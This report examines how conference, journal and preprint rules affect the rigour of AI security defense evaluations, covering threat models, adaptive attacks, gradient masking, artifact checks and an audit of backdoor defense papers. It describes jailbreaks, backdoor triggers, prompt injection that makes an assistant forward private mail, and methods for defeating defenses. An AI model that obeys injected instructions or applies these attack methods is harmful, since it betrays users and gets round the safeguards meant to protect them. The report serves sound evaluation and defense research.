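# How publication venue shapes the rigor of AI security defense evaluations

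## What makes a test of an AI defense rigorous?

A defense is a method meant to keep an AI system working correctly or safely when someone attacks it. Research on defenses grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently worked out how to compute small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it. Researchers have since published defenses at machine-learning and security conferences, in science journals, and as preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for review. These venues differ in what they require of authors.

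Many published defenses failed once somebody else attacked them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and countermeasures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a history of defenses that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. It is hard to judge whether the venue plays a part in this without first knowing what a good test looks like.

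### Four kinds of attack

Some attacks alter a model's input, often too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is usually called an adversarial example. In one well-known case, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) misread the signs. One defense is adversarial training, in which the developer generates altered images during training and teaches the model their correct labels.

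A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger in the input. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to a 2017 attack called BadNets, which added a small patch to some of the training images and relabeled them as a class the attacker chose. The trained model then assigned that class to any image with the patch. Defenders try to remove suspicious images from the training data or to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model.

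Attacks on language models are mostly written in ordinary language. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get the model to do something its developer forbids. For example, a user might reword a request for dangerous instructions until a chatbot stops refusing. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. A stranger might send an email with hidden instructions that cause the recipient's AI assistant to forward private mail to the stranger. Developers defend against both attacks by filtering the model's inputs or outputs and by training the model to follow only instructions from trusted sources.

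### Saying what the defense is supposed to stop

An attacker who could rewrite the model would defeat any of the methods above, so the designers of a defense have to state which attacker they have in mind, and this statement is called the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), the field's best-known guide to testing defenses for image classifiers, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

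For images the last part can be exact. Write x for the original picture and x′ for the altered one. The attacker may use any x′ for which

D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where D measures how different the two pictures are and ε is a small limit. Under one common choice of D, no single pixel value may change by more than ε. If values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.031 lets the attacker shift each of them by 8 steps out of 256.

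The guide follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century, which says that defenders should assume the attacker knows how the system works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key or a fresh random number, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the model. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model has "white-box" access, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs.

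A precise threat model makes a defense's claim refutable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example of a claim of 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full white-box access and may change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Anyone with the model can try to disprove that claim. The threat model also protects the defense's designers, because an attack counts as a break only if it succeeds within the threat model the defense claimed to cover. An attack that exceeds the stated limit may still teach something useful.

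A rigorous test is harder to define for language models than for classifiers. A classifier has one task, and its mistakes are easy to count. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) points out that a general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure, and there is no obvious counterpart for text to the perturbation bound ε.

### The numbers in a defense paper

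Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. If a classifier gets 95% of ordinary pictures right and 9% of attacked ones, its robust accuracy is 9%.

Papers on language models more often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that this rate depends on the threat model, the set of harmful requests, the judge that decides what counts as success, and how the researchers combine repeated attempts. The last of these can outweigh all the others. Suppose each try at a jailbreak has a 5% chance of working, independently of the others. A team that counts single tries will report 5%. A team that allows fifty tries per request, and counts a success if any of them works, will report 92% for the same model. Two papers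 can easily differ in this way, and readers then can't tell from the rates which system is safer.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is also a weak point. It is often another AI model, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such judges can be fooled. The researchers checked their successful attacks by hand.

A rigorous test also measures how much a defense interferes with legitimate use, since a model that refuses every request would have a perfect security record. The 2019 guide therefore recommends reporting accuracy on ordinary inputs alongside robust accuracy. For AI agents (systems that use a language model to take actions), the corresponding measure is the false alarm rate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a defense that stops 95% of attacks but is unusable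 because it flags 40% of legitimate behavior. The survey finds that most published evaluations omit the false alarm rate.

Finally, researchers compare a new defense against a baseline, which is an earlier or simpler method. If the baseline's designers reported 99% accuracy and someone later cut that to 80%, the new defense has to beat 80%. Carlini and colleagues say plainly that the original result is wrong.

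### The attacker moves second

In a static test, researchers replay a fixed set of attacks that were made without the defense in mind. An adaptive attack is designed against one particular defense, using knowledge of how it works.

Outside the laboratory, a company deploys its defense first, and attackers then study it and can keep changing their approach for as long as the defense stays the same. A static test reverses this order. The defender already knows all the attacks and can adjust the defense until every one of them fails.

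Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt injection defenses against both fixed and adaptive attacks. One defense marks off the trusted part of the model's input with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, and had success rates as low as 1%. An automated search that revised its attacks based on how well earlier ones had done raised the success rate above 95% for both defenses.

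Building such an attack is a small research project. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe the steps in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The attackers read the paper and the code and guess why existing attacks fail. They write a new loss function, a formula that scores how close an altered input is to fooling the model, and choose an algorithm to optimize it. Then they run the attack, learn from what went wrong and start again. Designers who test their own defenses often reuse an attack tailored to an older defense and call it adaptive without changing it to target their own.

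In 2020, Tramèr's team argued that this work could not be automated. That has partly changed, as Nasr's team bypassed many defenses with general-purpose search and reinforcement learning. Human attackers still did better in 2025. On a selected set of test scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in every scenario.

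A rigorous test also lets the attack run for a long time, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of computation but not 1,000. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to defeat is no more robust than one that takes a second.

### Claims about attacks nobody has tried

A defense is secure if no attack within the threat model works. Carlini's group calls this a negative goal. The defender has to rule out every such attack, including those nobody has invented yet, while an attacker needs only one that works. Experiments can therefore refute a claim of security but cannot prove it. According to Nasr's team, a test can show at most that evaluators tried hard to break the defense and failed.

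If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. That is often acceptable in ordinary reliability testing, because ordinary users will rarely hit a failure either. An attacker, however, will search for the inputs that fail. For this reason, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, does not count evidence about random corruption as evidence about an adaptive adversary.

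Testing a model on a few hundred harmful prompts can rule out common failures but provides little evidence about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the strength of the evidence when none of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used benchmark AdvBench, draws a harmful answer. That result is roughly 14 times as likely if the model fails on 0.5% of such prompts as if it fails on 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is close to no evidence at all.

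By the same arithmetic, if a skilled attacker's campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one, a single failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 0.1% case. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real campaign, but they suggest putting effort into better attackers before longer lists of prompts.

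### Scoring several attacks at once

Careful designers try more than one attack, and then they have to boil the results down to one number. Athalye and colleagues give the rule: count an input as safe only if every attack fails on it. In symbols,

robust accuracy = mean over images x of [ min over attacks a of f(a(x)) ]

Here a(x) is the image altered by attack a, and f equals 1 if the model still classifies it correctly and 0 otherwise. One successful attack makes the minimum for that image 0.

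A rigorous test counts the model as correct on an image only if it classifies that image correctly under every attack. Computing accuracy against each attack separately and reporting the lowest figure can overstate robustness. Suppose a designer runs attacks A and B on 100 images, each attack fools the model on 40 of them, and 10 of those images fool it under both. The lowest per-attack accuracy is 60%, but at least one attack succeeds on 70 images, so the model's accuracy against both attacks is only 30%.

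| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| A succeeds | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model classifies 60 of the 100 images correctly under attack A and 60 under attack B, so a paper that reports the worse of the two results will give its accuracy as 60%. But a real attacker would use whichever attack worked on each image. Each attack succeeds on 40 images, and both succeed on 10 of the same images, so at least one succeeds on 70 (40 + 40 − 10) and the correct score is 30%.

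The size of the error depends on how many images fool the model under both attacks. The two methods would both give 60% if the attacks fooled the model on the same 40 images, but the correct score would be 20% if the attacks had no successes in common. Carlini and colleagues concede that the score against the worst single attack is often close to the correct one in practice. They still want the per-image score, partly because it prevents comparisons in which defense A looks better against one attack, defense B looks better against another, and nobody can say which is stronger.

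Even the 30% is only an upper limit. A third attack can lower it and can never raise it.

### Gradient masking

People who attack image classifiers usually use the gradient, which measures how much the model's error would grow if each pixel changed slightly. The standard attack shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, trims the total change back to the permitted ε, and repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times.

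Some defenses disrupt the gradients that attackers use without fixing the model's underlying weakness. Altered images that fool the model still exist within the allowed limit on changes, but the attacker's optimizer cannot find them. This is called gradient masking, and it makes robust accuracy look far higher than it is. Athalye and colleagues found a form of it in seven of the nine defenses they examined from one 2018 conference.

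"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three ways a defense can keep an attacker from getting useful gradients. The defense may include an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding, which the attacker can replace with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. It may add randomness when the model runs, so that a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. The attacker can then average over many draws. Or it may chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes, in which case the attacker can rewrite the problem to remove the long chain.

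A reader does not need to mount any of these attacks to suspect gradient masking. The 2019 guide lists warning signs, all of them results that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- An attack that takes a single step does better than one that takes many.
- An attack that only queries the model does better than one with full access to it.
- Random changes turn up successful alterations that the gradient attack missed.
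- A larger ε does not bring more successful attacks.
- An attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images. At ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn any picture into a plain gray square, so accuracy better than guessing is impossible there.

Thermometer encoding, one of the 2018 defenses, had such a sign in its own reported results. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, and the jump from zero to one has no useful gradient. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs under their white-box attack. Images they had made against a different model cut accuracy further, to 67%, even though that attack needs less access to the defended model. When Athalye's team used a smooth approximation of the jumps to calculate gradients, accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% at the same ε, so adding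 thermometer encoding had made the model less robust.

Gradient masking can occur even in a model with no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports gradients of exactly zero in classifiers for voting data, and traces them to the limited precision with which computers store numbers. A modified loss function avoided the problem.

Effective attacks are harder to build for language models because text is discrete and small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text still unreliable. When an off-the-shelf optimizer fails against a defended chatbot, the most likely explanation may be that the optimizer is weak.

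Carlini and colleagues warn against turning their guide into a form for reviewers to fill in. They write that useless defenses could satisfy every item on the checklist, and that some of the strongest defenses known in 2019 did not satisfy them all.

### Four points of comparison

Four features of a defense paper are nonetheless visible from outside, and venues can be compared on them.

The most important requirement is adaptive testing, in which the designers attack their own defense with full knowledge of it and describe what they tried. Without it, the other results mean little. A standard set of attacks helps but is not enough. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for image classifiers, runs the same ensemble of attacks on every model and still invites outsiders to submit adaptive ones. For AI agents, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* finds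 that most evaluations still use a fixed attack strategy.

Baselines are easier to check. A sound comparison includes the undefended model and the best earlier defense, and it uses the accuracy that defense kept after other researchers attacked it.

A test is reproducible if other people can rerun it. In practice they need the code and the trained model, because an eight-page conference paper rarely specifies a defense completely. Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses they examined as attacking them.

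Later breaks are the strongest available evidence about a defense, but they need the most careful interpretation. An attack counts as a break only if it stays within the defense's stated threat model. A defense with no known break may be strong, or nobody may have tried to break it. Carlini's group estimated in 2019 that for every ten defense papers on the preprint server arXiv, only one paper set out to re-examine earlier defenses. A venue whose papers attract more attackers will also show more breaks, even if its defenses are no worse.

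## What does each kind of venue ask of a defense paper?

A venue's written rules can affect how authors test a defense, and so can reviewers who insist on good tests whether or not a rule requires it. The rules are easier to compare. At three of the largest security conferences and at NeurIPS (2026), one of the three main machine-learning conferences, the rules cover code, ethics and page limits in detail, but none requires an adaptive attack.

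### Threat models at security conferences

USENIX Security, one of four leading academic conferences on computer security, has separate instructions for papers on the security of machine learning. Every such paper must include a threat model that states who the attacker is, which parts of the system the attacker can reach, and how general and practical the attack is. Papers on robustness must consider an adversary who is trying to make the system fail. Papers that only show that a model copes well with noisy data are out of scope, and the chairs reject them without review.

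The 2026 *Call for Papers* for ACM's Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) requires the same four elements for the machine-learning track, plus an evaluation linked to the threat model. The assumed attack must be plausible in practice. Authors who think their paper needs no threat model must justify this when they choose the track.

These rules exclude many vague claims, but the designers of a defense still choose which attacker to assume. Suppose a team builds a filter for prompt injections and states in its threat model that the attacker doesn't know the filter exists. The team can then replay a public set of older attacks, report that 2% succeed, and arguably meet every written requirement. A CCS reviewer could reasonably object that the threat model is implausible because attackers do find out about deployed filters, but the reviewer has to think of that objection.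 Neither conference includes Kerckhoffs' principle in its rules or asks for an adaptive attack.

The four elements also suit attack papers better than defense papers. CCS explains generality as showing that an attack works across several kinds of model, but a defense needs to be tested against an attack built specifically for it.

The NDSS Symposium, which focuses on networks and systems, requires neither a threat model nor an adaptive attack, and it may reject papers that contribute mainly to AI. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also does not ask for an adaptive attack in its rules for review, artifacts and ethics. IEEE SaTML, a younger conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, invites papers on both new attacks and new defenses, so its reviewers are more likely to know both.

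### Quality scores and checklists at NeurIPS

NeurIPS takes papers from every part of machine learning, so its review instructions have to work for all of them. Reviewers score each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality. Under quality, they consider whether theory or experiments support the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses. A reviewer who knows the history of broken defenses can use the quality criterion to oppose a paper that lacks an adaptive attack, but a reviewer from another part of the field may see a table with ten standard attacks and consider the claim well supported.

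Authors also have to fill in a checklist, and none of the 16 questions on the NeurIPS list is about adaptive attacks. One question asks for error bars or similar statistics, which help with most experiments but can mislead in defense evaluations. If a paper reports robust accuracy of 80%, plus or minus one point, the error bar only measures variation across repeats of the same attack, and a better attack could still lower the accuracy to 30%.

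NeurIPS's scale for the overall recommendation is fairly lenient about testing. It gives "limited evaluation" as an example of a fault that a technically solid paper can have and still earn a borderline acceptance. NeurIPS also asks area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, to encourage risky ideas, because new approaches can't be expected to match the best existing results at first. That advice is sensible for a new training method, since a mediocre first result may improve later. It fits a defense paper less well, because the paper's main claim is that the defense resists attack, and there is very little evidence for that claim without a serious attack.

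The conferences pay somewhat more attention to earlier work. USENIX requires authors to discuss all the related work they know of. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS treated anything that appeared online after March 1 as contemporaneous, and reviewers were generally not supposed to reject a paper over a comparison with it. The rule protects authors whose rivals publish first. It also appears to cover attacks, so a team could submit a defense that an attack posted in April had already undermined. NeurIPS still expects authors to cite such work and compare against it where feasible.

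| Conference | Threat model required? | Adaptive attack required? | Code due with the submission? | Reviews published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Yes, for work on ML security | No | Yes, or an explanation | No provision |
| CCS 2026 | Yes, in the ML track, unless justified | No | Yes, if the results depend on it, or a justification | No provision |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Not in its rules on review | Not in its rules on review | Encouraged | A summary with the committee's concerns |
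| NDSS Symposium 2027 | No | No | No, encouraged after acceptance | No provision |
| NeurIPS 2026 | No | No | Encouraged | Yes, with the discussion |

### Who reviews, and for how long

Conference reviewers are volunteers, mostly researchers who submit papers themselves. ICML, another of the main machine-learning conferences, requires every paper to have a qualified author nominated as a reviewer. Each ICML submission must receive at least three reviews. CCS divides its program committee into tracks, so people who chose to review machine-learning security handle most of the defense papers.

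At the security conferences, authors wait about three months for a decision. USENIX allows 100 days from submission to notification in each of its two yearly cycles. The two CCS cycles in 2026 took 85 and 79 days on the published schedule, and the two NDSS Symposium cycles take 84 and 77. These periods include an early round of rejections and time for authors to respond. In 2026, NeurIPS gave reviewers four weeks, from May 29 to June 25, to write their first reviews.

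Four weeks might be enough for one expert to build an adaptive attack against one defense, but no reviewer does that for every assigned paper, and none of these conferences asks for it. Reviewers therefore have to judge the authors' own attack from its description.

Reviewers may not see the description of the attack. USENIX, CCS, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and NeurIPS all tell reviewers that they need not read appendices or supplementary material. Main texts run to 12 or 13 pages at the security conferences and nine at NeurIPS. A team short of space might well describe the defense in the main text and move the details of the attack (the loss function, the number of steps, the variants that failed) to an appendix. A reviewer would need those details to spot gradient masking.

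### What happens when a reviewer notices a missing attack

Suppose a reviewer does object that a promising defense has faced only static tests. The conferences differ in what they let authors do next.

The NDSS Symposium gives reviewers the most power. They can ask for a major revision with a list of tasks, which may include new experiments, and then decide whether the authors have completed them. For the 2027 conference, authors have three weeks to revise in the summer cycle and four in the fall. A reviewer can use the task list to make acceptance conditional on an adaptive attack, though three weeks is a short time for a serious one.

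CCS allows only minor revisions, which can include minor experiments. An adaptive attack is not a minor experiment, because it can overturn the paper's main result. USENIX has a similar problem. Its reviewers can accept a paper on condition that a shepherd, a committee member who oversees the final changes, approves it. They are supposed to use this option when they expect to be just as enthusiastic about the paper after the changes, but they can't be sure of that before an adaptive attack has been run. A reviewer who takes these rules literally has to accept the defense without the test or reject it.

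The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has no conditional acceptance. Reviewers can request new material while the authors are responding to reviews, but otherwise they decide on the paper as submitted. Every accepted paper's PDF includes a meta-review of under 500 words with the committee's reasons for acceptance and any remaining concerns, which could include that the attacks were weak. A shepherd removes a concern once the authors have dealt with it, and the authors may print a reply.

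At NeurIPS, authors cannot upload a revised paper during review, but they can report new results in replies of up to 10,000 characters per review. The reviews and replies become public if NeurIPS accepts the paper. ICML now also publishes the original submission, so readers can compare it with the final paper and see whether the authors included an adaptive attack from the start or added it only after a reviewer asked. ICLR, the third main machine-learning conference, has for years posted reviews of rejected papers as well.

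Published reviews help readers decide how far to trust the original test, though they don't improve the test itself. A reviewer's unanswered question about adaptive attacks, for example, is a useful warning.

### How artifact evaluation works

Security conferences are stricter about code than NeurIPS is. An artifact is any material behind a paper's results, such as source code, data or a trained model. Artifact evaluation checks, separately from paper review, that this material is available and works. USENIX Security has the most demanding version.

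1. The authors add an appendix to their submission that lists the artifacts and links to them anonymously, or explains why they cannot share them. USENIX gives them three extra days to upload the files, which they may not change afterwards.
2. The program committee reviews the paper and can consult the artifacts while it decides.
3. If the committee accepts the paper, the authors replace the anonymous link with a permanent public one. An artifact evaluation committee checks that the material is there. Acceptance depends on this for every submitted artifact that the authors are able to make public.
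4. The authors may then ask the artifact committee to check that the code runs.
5. They may also ask it to check that the code reproduces the paper's results. For its 2026 conference, USENIX made the availability check mandatory and left these last two checks optional.

Conferences commonly mark each level with a badge. ACM CAIS, a newer conference, calls its badges "Available," "Functional" and "Results Reproduced" in its *Call for Artifacts*.

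CCS also asks for artifacts at submission if the results depend on an implementation or an experiment, and it rejects papers whose links lead to empty or dubious files. Evaluation by its artifact committee is optional. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy offers checks of availability, functionality and reproducibility for accepted papers, but warns that it has less time for evaluation than other conferences do. The NDSS Symposium encourages authors to take part in artifact evaluation.

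NeurIPS lets authors attach code and data in a single file of up to 100 megabytes. Reviewers may run the code but are not required to, and NeurIPS advises them to use an isolated environment because nobody has vetted it. Under the checklist, authors may decline to release their code unless it is central to the contribution, but they must offer some reasonable way to reproduce the results.

A defended language model can be too large to submit with a paper. A model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is 140 times the NeurIPS limit. CCS lets authors provide a representative sample when artifacts are too large to host anonymously. A sample of a dataset may be enough to check a method, but testing a defended model by attacking it requires the whole model.

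The rules also let authors keep some material private. USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a possible reason not to publish an artifact. That makes sense for code that attacks systems in use, but it is a worrying reason to withhold a defense, because it suggests that the defense works only while attackers can't study it. In 2025, ACM CCS's *Call for Artifacts* let authors submit artifacts for evaluation even if they did not intend to release them, so a favorable evaluation did not guarantee that outside attackers could get the code.

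### Why a working artifact can contain a wrong security test

Artifact evaluators check whether a paper's code reproduces its results. If the attack in the code is weak, it will be equally weak when the evaluators run it.

Thermometer encoding, a 2018 image defense, reported 80% robust accuracy, which fell to 30% under a better attack. ICLR accepted the paper without artifact evaluation. If a committee had downloaded the code, run the paper's white-box attack and measured 80%, it would have been right to award every badge, because the code was available, ran, and reproduced the published number. The mistake was in the choice of attack, and rerunning the same attack would not have revealed it.

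The same applies to a bug in the attack code, such as a script that should calculate gradients through the whole defended system but accidentally skips one component. The script would run without errors and produce the table in the paper. An evaluator would have to read the code with the threat model in mind, or write a different attack, to notice the problem. CCS describes checking whether code runs, scripts execute, datasets load, and the key results can be reproduced "within reasonable effort."

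Timing also limits the process, because USENIX opens its evaluation only to papers it has already accepted. An evaluator who suspected a weak attack could tell the authors or the chairs, but reviewers would have made their decision weeks earlier.

Artifacts can still help security testing a great deal, mostly after publication. With working code and a trained model, outsiders can skip most of the work of rebuilding a defense and start attacking it within a week. For a defense paper, the mandatory check that files are publicly available may therefore matter more than the optional check that they reproduce the results.

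### Science journals and preprint servers

At a journal, an editor decides whether to send a paper out, picks a few referees, and can ask for several rounds of revision over many months. No conference deadline forces a decision, so a referee who wants an adaptive attack can insist on one before recommending acceptance. In theory, this gives journal referees more leverage over a defense paper than reviewers at any other venue.

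The general policies of Nature Portfolio, *Science* and PNAS cover biology and physics as well as computer science, and they don't prescribe any particular attack for testing an AI defense. Whether a defense is tested against a good attack therefore depends on which referees the editor invites. *Scientific Reports*, a large Nature Portfolio journal, asks referees to judge whether a paper is technically sound and leaves readers to judge its importance. For a defense, soundness ought to include a serious attempt to break it. But a referee who mainly works on medical imaging, say, may reasonably take soundness to mean that the authors trained the models properly and did the statistics correctly.

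These publishers expect authors to say how readers can get the code behind a paper's main claims, and usually to share it. This expectation resembles the availability check at USENIX Security. Routine journal review has no artifact committee to install and run the code, although individual referees may do so.

The preprint server arXiv does not referee papers. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like genuine scholarship, and most papers appear within days. arXiv does not require a threat model, an adaptive attack or code. Many conference papers also appear there. USENIX, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and NeurIPS let authors post preprints while a paper is under review, and the NDSS Symposium permits this but does not encourage it. A preprint may therefore be unreviewed, rejected by reviewers, or an early copy of a paper that a conference later accepted.

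### Correcting a defense paper after publication

When somebody breaks a published defense, the original paper keeps circulating with its old numbers. What readers can learn from the paper itself depends on where it appeared.

Journals have the most formal procedures for correcting or disputing a published paper. Authors can publish a correction for a mistake that leaves the main conclusions standing. An editor can retract a paper whose conclusions are no longer reliable. Critics can also submit a comment, and Nature Portfolio journals publish these as "Matters Arising" after peer review, often with a reply from the original authors. The journal links the comment to the paper, so a reader who finds a defense on the journal's site can also find an attack reported in the comment. *Science* and PNAS publish technical comments and letters for a similar purpose.

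The current calls of USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS describe no such procedure. CCS warns that ACM may retract papers that violate ACM's publication policies. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's published status for breaches of its code of ethics, and it lets authors make minor changes for a short time after the conference. None of these rules covers a defense that its designers tested honestly but badly.

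A critic of a conference paper therefore usually has to write a new paper and get it accepted. This has become harder at USENIX Security, which lists "No Replication submissions" among the changes for 2027. USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and the NDSS Symposium all accept systematizations of knowledge, papers that examine a whole body of earlier work. A critic who has broken ten related defenses could write one. CCS does not accept systematizations, and its machine-learning track considers collections of examples and trial-and-error probes out of scope. A short paper that breaks one defense would be a poor fit for that track unless it also had a more general finding.

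NeurIPS sets a similar hurdle for negative results, which must be surprising and contradict a popular belief. So many defenses have been broken that another break will surprise few reviewers. The critic can instead submit the attack as a general paper, because NeurIPS accepts new insights about existing methods as original work.

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets up a new track for 2026, for studies that confirm, partly replicate or fail to reproduce published claims. A separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, reviews the papers. Authors present them at NeurIPS, but the papers don't appear in its proceedings. The track covers claims published since 2025 in top machine-learning conferences and journals, which excludes the older image defenses. It could suit a paper that presents a new attack on a recent defense, because the call invites studies of whether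 a claim holds beyond the original experiments. A study that only reran the original code would, like artifact evaluation, leave the defense untested against new attacks.

Preprints are the easiest to correct. Authors who want to can post a new version on arXiv with lower numbers or withdraw the paper, though earlier versions stay visible. A critic can't change the paper but can post an attack as a separate preprint within days. Critics of conference papers often do the same, as in the dispute over Sabre, an image defense from the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The conference PDF of a broken defense usually doesn't mention the attack, so readers have to search for later papers that cite the defense.

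## Do security conferences test defenses harder than machine-learning conferences?

Security conferences may test defenses harder, but the evidence is thin, and most of it comes from one audit that covers only backdoor defenses. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) collected the papers on these defenses that nine leading conferences published between 2018 and 2025. Four were security conferences (USENIX Security, CCS, NDSS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy), and five publish machine-learning research (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the computer vision conference CVPR, and AAAI, which covers AI in general).

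The team read 183 papers by hand and noted each one's datasets, attacks, baselines and metrics, and whether the defense's designers had considered an adaptive attacker. The designers had done so in about 58% of the papers overall, with roughly 67% at the security conferences and 55% at the machine-learning conferences.

A third of the security papers and nearly half of the machine-learning papers skipped the most important test of a defense. Most of these papers came out years after the 2019 guide by Carlini's group explained why the test matters.

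### How much the 12-point gap can tell

Abad's team lists 183 papers, with 48 from the security conferences, 133 from the machine-learning conferences, and two on popular older defenses from other venues. NeurIPS supplied 45 papers but CCS only five, which is too few to rank individual conferences reliably.

Sixty-seven percent of 48 is about 32 papers, and 55% of 133 is about 73. If six of those 32 security papers had skipped the adaptive attack, the two shares would have been almost equal. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two shares gives

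standard error = √(0.67 × 0.33 / 48 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 133) ≈ 0.080

The measured gap is 12 points, with a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors on each side) of about −4 to +28. That range runs from machine-learning conferences being slightly stricter to security conferences being far stricter. If there were no real difference, a gap of at least 12 points in either direction would still turn up about one time in six.

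The team tried to include every backdoor defense paper at these conferences, and the gap needs no interval as a description of those papers. An interval is needed to infer how the two kinds of conference tend to behave, and so what to expect of next year's papers. The sample is too small for that. With the same mix of venues, the team would have needed about 310 papers for the interval around a 12-point gap to exclude zero.

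The security papers are also newer, with about 81% dating from 2023 or later, compared with 72% of the machine-learning papers. If adaptive testing became more common over the period, part of the gap in testing between the two groups is due to publication date rather than venue.

### What a yes-or-no count leaves out

According to the audit's introduction, researchers "almost never" test backdoor defenses against attackers who know about them, but the audit found that 58% of the papers considered such an attacker. The 58% figure is more trustworthy because it comes from reading the papers one by one.

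A count of adaptive tests is still a poor measure of how hard researchers tried to break a defense. Suppose one team adds a term to an old attack's loss function, runs it overnight and reports that the defense held. Another team spends a month on four attacks and describes how each one failed. Both papers count as having an adaptive test. Abad and colleagues themselves say that considering an adaptive attacker isn't enough to show that a defense works.

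The quality of adaptive tests probably varies even more for language models, because attackers have weaker general-purpose tools and the results depend more on their skill. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing language-model defenses is more like traditional computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for a particular target, than like the work on image classifiers, where attackers had strong general-purpose optimizers.

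The 12-point gap understates the difference in rigor between venues if reviewers at security conferences insist on better adaptive attacks as well as more of them, but overstates it if they accept a token attack because the paper includes the threat model requested in the call for papers. Determining which is true would require grading the attacks.

### Audits of other defenses

Other audits are of limited help because they rarely separate the venues. The closest match concerns federated learning, in which many data owners, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Each client sends updates to a central server, and a malicious client's updates can ruin the model. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 defenses against such attacks. About 40% of the papers used only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels, that earlier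 work had shown to be weak. About 30% used no dataset except MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Around half gave every client the same mix of data, which makes malicious updates easier to spot.

Khan and colleagues describe the 50 works as top-tier, but they cite more than a dozen of them as preprints and don't report results by venue. Their list of attacks includes weak tests from both kinds of conference. By their classification, trimmed mean, a 2018 ICML defense that discards the most extreme updates before averaging, was tested only on MNIST and only against random noise. GAAvernor, from USENIX Security in 2020, used four datasets but also relied on random noise. EIFFeL, from CCS in 2022, faced four attacks, including an optimized attack that can be tailored to the server's averaging rule. Three examples can't establish a rate, but GAAvernor shows that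 security reviewers didn't always catch a weak attack.

Two other sources are relevant but do not answer the question. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of protecting its Gemini models, criticizes many academic evaluations for relying on non-adaptive attacks but does not compare venues. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) lists survey papers by venue, but its counts of the attack and defense papers each survey cites do not show how rigorously defenses were tested.

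### Small pictures and old attacks

The backdoor audit is more informative about what designers tested against. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories and is much closer to what a deployed classifier has to handle. The audit's conclusion makes the much stronger claim that 73% of defenses used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the typical paper used three datasets, so the introduction's weaker version, given above, is safer to repeat.

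The most common attacks were BadNets (2017), a patch attack, and Blended (2017), which lays a faint second picture over some of the training images. The newest of the five most common attacks is from 2021, as is the newest of the five most common baselines. Fine-Pruning (2018) and STRIP (2019) were among the three most common baselines.

Some reliance on older attacks and defenses is unavoidable. A paper from 2020 could not have used an attack from 2023, and a list that pools eight years of papers will favor older methods. But three quarters of the papers appeared in 2023 or later, when newer attacks and defenses were available. If a defense from 2025 beats five baselines from 2021 or earlier, it shows progress since 2021, but readers learn very little about whether it is the best defense available.

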